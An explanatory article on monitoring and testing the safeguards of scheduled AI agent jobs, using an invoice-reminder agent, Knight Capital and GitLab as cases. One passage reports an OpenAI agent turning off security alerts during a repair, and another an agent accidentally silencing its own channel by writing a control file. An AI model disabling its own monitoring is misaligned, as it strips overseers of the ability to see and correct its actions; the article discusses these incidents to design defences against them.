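Workato, a general platform for automating office tasks, emails the workspace owner the first time an automation hits a new type of error and after three consecutive failures of the step that starts it, according to its *Error notification emails*. After 60 such failures, it stops the automation. Alerting on the first new error is the better default for nightly jobs, but the alert should go to the person who runs the job, since the workspace owner may not know it.

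### Alarms that fail together with the job

The gateway in Wu's system, which connects the agent to its chat apps, was once down for nine hours. Three alarms should have reported this, and Wu gives a different reason for each failure:

1. A filter for quiet hours held back messages on both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies.
2. A program that checked whether the gateway was alive wrote a warning to a log but didn't send an alert.
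3. A restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway worked again.

These three alarms had permanent flaws, so they would have failed in the same way at the next overnight outage. Adding a fourth alarm of the same quality would not have helped much. If each alarm had instead failed independently 10% of the time, all three would have failed together only once in 1,000 outages.

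Wu concluded that an alert path must not depend on the thing it reports on. Alerts about the gateway now travel by a second route that keeps working when the gateway fails. By the same rule, the invoice job's alerts must not go through the company's mail server, because they wouldn't arrive if that server stopped. The monitor should also run on a different machine from the job, since closing the lid of the operator's laptop would stop both if they ran there. It should use a different account and send alerts by text message or through another service.

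The monitor can fail as well. In Wu's system, a watchdog script was down for seven days because nothing was checking it. Malformed text had made a standard Mac tool abort, and the script's settings made it exit when that happened. Wu then gave the watchdog an alarm for its own errors and had it regularly update a small file. A separate job can check the file's age, and if the file is too old, the watchdog has stopped. The file is more dependable than the alarm, because an old version of the Mac's command shell had silently disabled an alarm of that kind.

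That separate job can also stop, and so can any job added to watch it. Two monitors on different machines that check each other are a practical compromise, because someone still gets an alert if only one fails. A short daily message from the monitor, such as "12 of 12 jobs reported", lets a person notice when it doesn't arrive. A busy person could easily miss its absence, so the message works best as a backup.

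An agent can also disable its own means of communication by accident. Wu's agent had finished handling an alert and saved a note, "task complete", in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. If that file contained anything, the agent framework, OpenClaw, instructed the model to answer with a fixed code word when nothing needed attention, and the gateway removed the code word from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, the user got an empty reply to every message, even though each component worked as designed.

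Wu's fix blocked the agent's file tools from writing to any file that controls the system. OpenClaw's August release no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md while running, so that file no longer causes this problem, but other control files still can.

ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. The company disclosed the incident in October. The invoice agent should therefore have no access to the monitor, the alert settings or the list of expected runs. If it needs to change one of them, it can ask the operator.

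### How many alarms are false

A missing completion signal or a failed comparison with the mail log is fairly strong evidence of a problem. Alarms from a model that judges each run are much weaker. Suppose such a judge flags 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of good ones, and 5% of runs are faulty. Out of 1,000 runs:

| | Faulty runs | Good runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge raises an alarm | 41 | 132 |
| Judge raises no alarm | 9 | 818 |
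| Total | 50 | 950 |

The judge catches most of the faults, but only 41 of its 173 alarms, or 24%, are real. Good runs are so much more common that even a modest error rate on them outweighs the correct alarms. If *r* is the share of runs that are faulty, *s* the share of faulty runs flagged and *f* the share of good runs flagged, then:

share of alarms that are real = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

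Making the job more reliable lowers the share of alarms that are real. If only 1% of runs are faulty, the judge raises about 8 real alarms and 138 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 18 is real. For half the alarms to be real when 5% of runs are faulty, the judge could flag at most 4.3% of good runs.

Under the original figures, one nightly job would raise about 63 alarms a year, which a careful operator could handle. Forty daily jobs would raise about seven alarms a day, more than five of them false. Investigating all seven at 10 minutes each would take over an hour a day.

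People who get this many false alarms tend to start ignoring them, which researchers who study hospitals call alarm fatigue. If the operator investigates only half of the alarms, chosen more or less at random, the share of faults caught drops from 82% to 41%. A more selective check that flags just 60% of faulty runs and 0.5% of good ones raises 30 real alarms and about 5 false ones per 1,000 runs. An operator who trusts this check and investigates every alarm catches 60% of the faults, compared with 41% for the operator who ignores half the alarms from the first check.

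Waiting for the judge to flag two runs in a row before alerting anyone would reduce false alarms if the judge's mistakes were independent. The chance of flagging two good runs in a row would then be only 1.9%, while a lasting fault would have a 68% chance of being flagged on both of its first two nights. But a judge that misreads some ordinary feature of the job, such as customers with two invoices, will probably misread it every night. Waiting also delays the alert by a night, which is too long if the job is sending wrong emails.

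It's usually better to let the judge choose which runs a person reads first, and to interrupt them only for alarms based on missing signals, mail logs and database records.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

A warning can also fail because nobody recognizes it as a warning. On August 1, 2012, the stock trading firm Knight Capital was using new software to send orders to the market. A technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers, which still contained an old, defective function called Power Peg. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, an internal system began emailing a group of employees about this at around 8:01 a.m. Before the market opened at 9:30, it sent 97 emails that named the order router and the error "Power Peg disabled".

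Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't review them when they arrived. After the market opened, the faulty server sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. In 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

The SEC doesn't describe Knight's employees as worn down by false alarms, although the case is often cited as a warning about too many alerts. The emails had no severity level, named owner or instruction, and "Power Peg disabled" could even sound reassuring to someone who knew that Knight had stopped using the function years earlier. A single message to one person, with the server's name and instructions for disconnecting it, would have had a better chance of prompting action than 97 copies of an error text.

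After trading began, senior employees at Knight saw a large position building up in one account, but the monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the account's limit, and couldn't stop new orders. Knight had no procedure for such incidents, so its technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

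An alert would therefore have been enough only if someone had acted on it before 9:30. After that, Knight needed an automatic stop. Any agent job that can do serious harm within minutes needs one too.

### Severity levels, digests and reading the output

An alert's severity should depend on what a person can still change. If the invoice job has held back 40 reminders at 2 a.m., a message at 8 a.m. is as useful as an immediate phone call. A job that is emailing people who aren't on its list is more urgent, because a person can still stop it from sending more.

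| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The job emails people who are not on the list or reaches its limit | The harness stops the job and the monitor phones the owner |
| The completion signal is missing, or the job has held reminders | Message to the owner for 8 a.m.; passes to the second person at 10 a.m. |
| The job dropped three customers because they had paid | One line in the morning digest |

Quiet hours should apply only to the second and third rows. An alert with no severity label should be delivered at any hour, because the missing label may be part of the fault.

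Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, gives similar advice in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. It recommends automated real-time monitoring that either halts the agent or passes the problem to a person. How strong the monitoring needs to be depends on the stakes, whether the action can be reversed and how much freedom the agent has. The paper also warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures, and that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

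Irreversible actions include sending messages, making payments and deleting data. A job that emails invoice reminders falls into this group, so the harness should check each email before it goes out instead of reporting mistakes the next morning. These categories are broad, so the operator still has to estimate the harm. Sending a wrong payment reminder and deleting a customer database are both irreversible, but only the deletion justifies waking someone up.

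A digest reduces interruptions by collecting minor events into one message. It should start with the exceptions and state how many runs the monitor expected and how many reported. A digest is a poor place for any problem that will repeat tonight, because another bad run can happen before anyone reads it. As with the agent's morning summary, people may stop opening digests after a month without problems. Researchers who study pilots and other operators call this automation complacency, the tendency to check a usually reliable system less carefully.

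Alarm fatigue and complacency need different remedies. Reducing false alarms helps with fatigue, but an operator who rarely sees an alarm may get out of practice at investigating one, and may assume that silence means the job is working. Looking at the job's output regularly is therefore useful even when the alarms are reliable.

In Wu's weekly half hour of reading, for example, the owner looks at how noisy the alerts are, how late messages arrive, how much information they contain and how good the replies are. Wu reports that this reading kept finding more silent failures than the automated checks did. An employee who inherits the invoice job may be tempted to skim. A specific task makes skimming harder, such as picking three customers from last night's list and looking up their invoices, their payments and the emails they received.

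Wu also tried to automate some of this reading with a daily job in which a model criticizes the previous day's messages. It found real problems, including a fabrication and two bugs in itself. It also wrongly reported that a message had been truncated, because it had seen only a sample of the text. A job like this can check every message every day, which no person will do for long, but it adds another source of false alarms and is itself a scheduled job that needs a completion signal.

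Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human checking as an open question and report concerns that people can't keep up as systems grow. An operator can at least measure the balance for their own jobs by recording whether each alarm was real and whether anyone acted on it. If, after a month or two, fewer than half the alarms have led to action, it makes sense to tighten the checks or move some alarms to the digest.

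## How to test that the safeguards themselves work

The bank check in the invoice job drops about three customers on most nights, so the operator can see that it works. The limit of 60 emails a night is harder to judge. If the job has never tried to send more than 60, its record would look the same even if a typo had disabled the limit on the first day.

If a guard hasn't fired for a long time, that can be a sign that it is broken. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a guard is broken, and a working one would fire on 1% of nights. A working guard then has a 2.6% chance (0.99^365) of staying quiet for a year, while a broken one always will. After a quiet year, the chance that the guard is broken is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.026), or 81%. If a working guard would fire on only one night in 1,000, a quiet year raises the chance from 10% to only 14%. Few operators know how often a guard should fire,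 so it is quicker to break something on purpose and see whether the guard fires.

### Checks that ran but checked nothing

In Wu's system, 67 of the 827 automated rule checks did nothing for months. The program that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a settings file, but the code for these 67 was in another field. The program ran an empty string, which can't produce an error, and recorded a pass. Wu discovered the problem when he added a new rule, violated it on purpose, and saw the check still pass.

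*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) describes a similar problem with 49 test assertions. They compared a program-generated table with a handwritten one. Once the handwritten table was gone, they compared the program's output with itself, so they passed whatever the table contained. The replacement test uses handwritten expected values. A test of the invoice job can do the same with a few made-up customers whose debts the operator already knows.

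The 60-day backup failure shows how a broken diagnostic tool can mislead people who are looking for a fault. Over several weeks, Wu's operators tested six explanations, including the drive's format, file ownership and a disconnected drive, and ruled them all out from the data. The operating system's log finally showed that macOS was denying disk access to programs started by cron, including the diagnostic tools that had reported "empty".

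Pointing those tools at a file known to exist would have exposed the problem, since an empty result would have been obviously wrong. Such a test has to run from the scheduler, because a tool that fails under cron may work when someone starts it by hand.

### How to break a job on purpose

Netflix routinely ran Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down live servers at random so that engineers would design services to survive these failures. *Chaos Engineering* (2017) defines the wider discipline as experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in production. Wu applies the idea to safeguards, requiring every new check to catch a deliberate violation before anyone relies on it.

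For the invoice job, a drill could go like this:

1. Build a safe copy with the same harness, gates and alert settings, but with made-up customers, a test mail server and a simulated bank feed.
2. Run the copy with nothing broken. If a check fails now, a failure later may have nothing to do with the drill.
3. Introduce one violation, such as an expired bank login.
4. Confirm that the gate blocks by looking at the test mail server. Read the stated reason as well, because a harness that crashed for some other reason would also send no emails.
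5. Confirm that the alert reaches the right person, and ask them what they would do next. A line in the alert log shows only that the harness tried to send something.
6. Restore the login, run the copy again and confirm that it succeeds.
7. Repeat the drill after any change to the model, prompt, tools, accounts or schedule, and at regular intervals.

If a safeguard can fail at any time, a failure will go unnoticed for about 15 days on average with monthly drills. Drills that need only code can run every night. Drills that involve a person have to be less frequent, or people will start ignoring the alerts.

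Faults are easiest to introduce between the harness and the outside service. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an injector that does this without changing the agent and can produce permanent, temporary or intermittent faults. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that labels each injected fault in the record of the run, so nobody later mistakes a test for a real failure. The model shouldn't see that label, since it might behave differently if it knew the fault was artificial.

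### Five drills for the invoice job

| Drill | What to break | What the job should do | What a person should receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired login | Revoke the copy's bank login | Hold all 40 reminders | "Bank login expired, 40 reminders held", with instructions for renewing it |
| Truncated data | Return 100 of the day's 130 payments with a success code | Notice the missing payments and hold the reminders | "Incomplete result: 100 of 130 payments" |
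| Timeout after sending | Let the test server send the reminder for invoice 1047, then drop its reply | Resend with the same idempotency key, so that exactly one email arrives | Nothing if the retry succeeds; otherwise, an alert that invoice 1047 is uncertain |
| Run that never starts | Switch off the schedule before 2 a.m. | Nothing, because it isn't running | An alarm from the monitor after the 7 a.m. deadline |
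| Blocked alert channel | Block the owner's usual channel and revoke the bank login | Hold all 40 reminders | The same alert by an independent route, passed to the second person if the owner doesn't reply |

The truncated data drill deserves the most attention because partial data led to more fabrication than any other fault in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues. The timeout drill needs a second version in which the test server sends the email 15 minutes late, because Li found that even strong models often duplicate a request that is still pending.

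Each drill should also check more than one result, because a drill that counts only duplicate emails can miss other failures. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected crashes and repeated requests into a system that carries out agents' actions. With every safeguard on, none of 200 tests repeated an action, compared with 117 of 200 in each of three simpler versions. Xu then turned off the step that checks the target system after a crash to see whether the action took effect. The system still repeated no actions, but in all 100 crashes that came just after an action, it could not determine whether the action had happened.

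Xu also broke the safeguards' own record-keeping. The full version does not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so when writing that evidence failed, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. The operator of the invoice job could run a similar test by filling the disk that holds the ledger of sent emails, which should make the job stop and report the reason.

### What a passing drill can miss

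People often validate a set of checks by showing that it passes a correct program and fails a badly broken one. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, tested how much that proves. Their eleven checks covered software that assembles a chat window from messages arriving late, twice or out of order. The checks passed the correct version and caught the broken one. But when they removed only the protection against repeated messages, all eleven checks still passed, because a second protection, which rejects old messages, had been catching the repeats.

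The invoice job's ledger and idempotency keys both prevent duplicate emails, so the timeout drill can pass when only one of them works. The operator should test each with the other turned off. Similarly, a broken gate can go unnoticed if the model itself holds back the reminders when the bank login expires. To test the gate alone, the operator can replace the model with a short script that tries to send all 40 reminders regardless.

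Xu and Tao added a twelfth check, then asked an outside reader who had not seen the test inputs to specify ten new faults. The checks caught five. They missed three because no test input made the faulty program behave differently. One of these made the program ignore capitalization when comparing session names, but no two names in the tests differed only in capitalization. The other two faults corrupted internal data that no check covered.

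Five new inputs caught all the missed faults with the pass conditions unchanged. Xu and Tao chose those inputs after studying the faults, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the checks would catch new faults. It does suggest varying the inputs before writing more rules. A drill in which the bank feed returns nothing, for instance, is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle a feed that returns 100 of 130 payments.

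Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, deleted safeguards one at a time to see whether any test would fail. His program checks evidence files and had 112 statements that could reject a bad one. The tests caught 37 of the 112 deletions. After he fixed four known defects and tested those fixes, the tests still caught only 39 of 119. Writing tests for the individual rejections raised that to 112 of 119.

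Hill acknowledges that some of that gain was inevitable, because he wrote the new tests to catch exactly these deletions. The study also covers only his own program. But it gives the invoice operator a practical method, which is to list every reason the harness can refuse to send an email and run a drill for each. The drill results also need checking. Seven times during the study, Hill's measuring tools reported success while measuring nothing, and one of them gave a perfect score.

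### GitLab's missing backups

On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, tried to empty the data folder of a spare database server and emptied the main one by mistake. The engineer stopped after a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the team then went through its possible sources for recovery:

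| Source | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Daily database backup | The storage folder was empty |
| Spare server | Engineers had already wiped it while trying to repair it |
| Cloud disk snapshots | Nobody had turned them on for the database servers, because the other backups seemed sufficient |
| Daily snapshot for the test environment | It was almost 24 hours old |
| Extra snapshot for the test environment | It was about six hours old |

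An engineer had happened to make the extra snapshot that afternoon to test a way of spreading the database's load. Without it, GitLab would have lost nearly a day of data instead of about six hours. The company still lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts, and the site was down for about 18 hours.

The daily backup had been failing because it used version 9.2 of the database's backup tool on a version 9.6 database. The scheduler emailed an error each time, but nobody saw the emails because the receiving mail server rejected them. They weren't set up for DMARC, a standard for authenticating senders.

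Making a backup fail on purpose and waiting for the message would have revealed the rejected emails. Checking the storage folder for a new file each day would also have caught this fault, but a backup file can exist and still be incomplete or unreadable. Only a restore shows whether the data can be recovered and how long that takes. GitLab needed around 18 hours just to copy its data from slow disks. It had not tested its backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so.

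GitLab now restores its main databases into a new system every day and runs queries on the result. Every hour it also restores a randomly chosen disk of customers' code and looks for recent changes. Four times a year it holds a "Game Day", a simulated disaster in which staff measure recovery times against their targets.

Before GitLab used a copy of its live database for tests, its snapshot process removed the webhooks (automatic messages to other systems) so that the copy couldn't trigger them by accident. The process that makes the invoice job's safe copy needs to remove customers' email addresses for the same reason.

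The invoice job's ledger should have a restore test, because the job may resend yesterday's reminders if it restarts without the ledger. The harness can restore last night's copy into an empty database and check for the 40 reminders the job sent. In Wu's system, a weekly restore of the newest backup could have revealed the 60-day failure within about a week.

### Whether drills prevent later failures

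Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents in the collection to see how much the automated checks had helped. The checks in place before each incident could not have fully prevented any of them, though they could have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of failure. After the repairs, Wu judged that the new checks gave at least half coverage against a repeat of 13 of the 15.

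This supports using checks to stop known failures from returning. It is weaker evidence that checks can't predict new failures, because the collection includes only incidents the checks had already missed, which made a score near zero almost certain. The figure of 13 is also a judgment by the people who built and ran the system, and it covers only that system and a few weeks of follow-up.

Wu also ran 16 tests that each deliberately broke something. Ten replayed old incidents, and six probed suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16 only after the blind-spot tests had led to new guards. Testing for failures that have not yet happened can therefore reveal gaps before they cause an incident.

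None of the 2026 work on fault injection for agents appears to measure whether regular drills reduce later failures in real use. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) injects faults to compare agents on a benchmark. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) used injected faults to compare safeguards on a six-component test system. Average recovery time fell from 28.7 minutes with basic monitoring to 8.4 minutes with three or more safeguards, though they concede that this baseline was weak. They measured the effect of working safeguards, not whether drills keep them working.

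The closest evidence on routine drills comes from Uber, which tests phone apps and uses AI only to operate them. Marcano, Mikowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* that Uber has run more than 180,000 tests since early 2024 in which it made background services fail. The tests found 23 weaknesses, 12 of which could have stopped people from requesting trips or ordering food. Engineers have fixed 17 of the 23. Uber confines the faults to test traffic because a live drill could leave a passenger stranded, but this means it can't test failures at outside companies, such as payment processors.

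Most of the discoveries came in the first few months, possibly because the apps became sturdier or because repeating the same tests revealed little new. Marcano and colleagues believe the 23 weaknesses would otherwise have caused real incidents, but they don't compare the number of incidents before and after the program. Fixes were also slow, with a median of 64 days, partly because the weaknesses weren't hurting customers yet. Until a weakness is fixed, it can still cause an incident.

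Practitioners seem convinced that game days, or planned failure drills, are useful. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of 50 industry sources, reports that they are becoming more common, partly as a way to improve communication within teams. A company with 40 recurring jobs could test the benefit by choosing 20 at random for monthly drills, then comparing how often the two groups failed over the next year and how long each failure went unnoticed. A difference is likely to appear sooner in detection time than in the number of failures, because a drill can make sure somebody hears about an expired bank login but can't stop the login from expiring.
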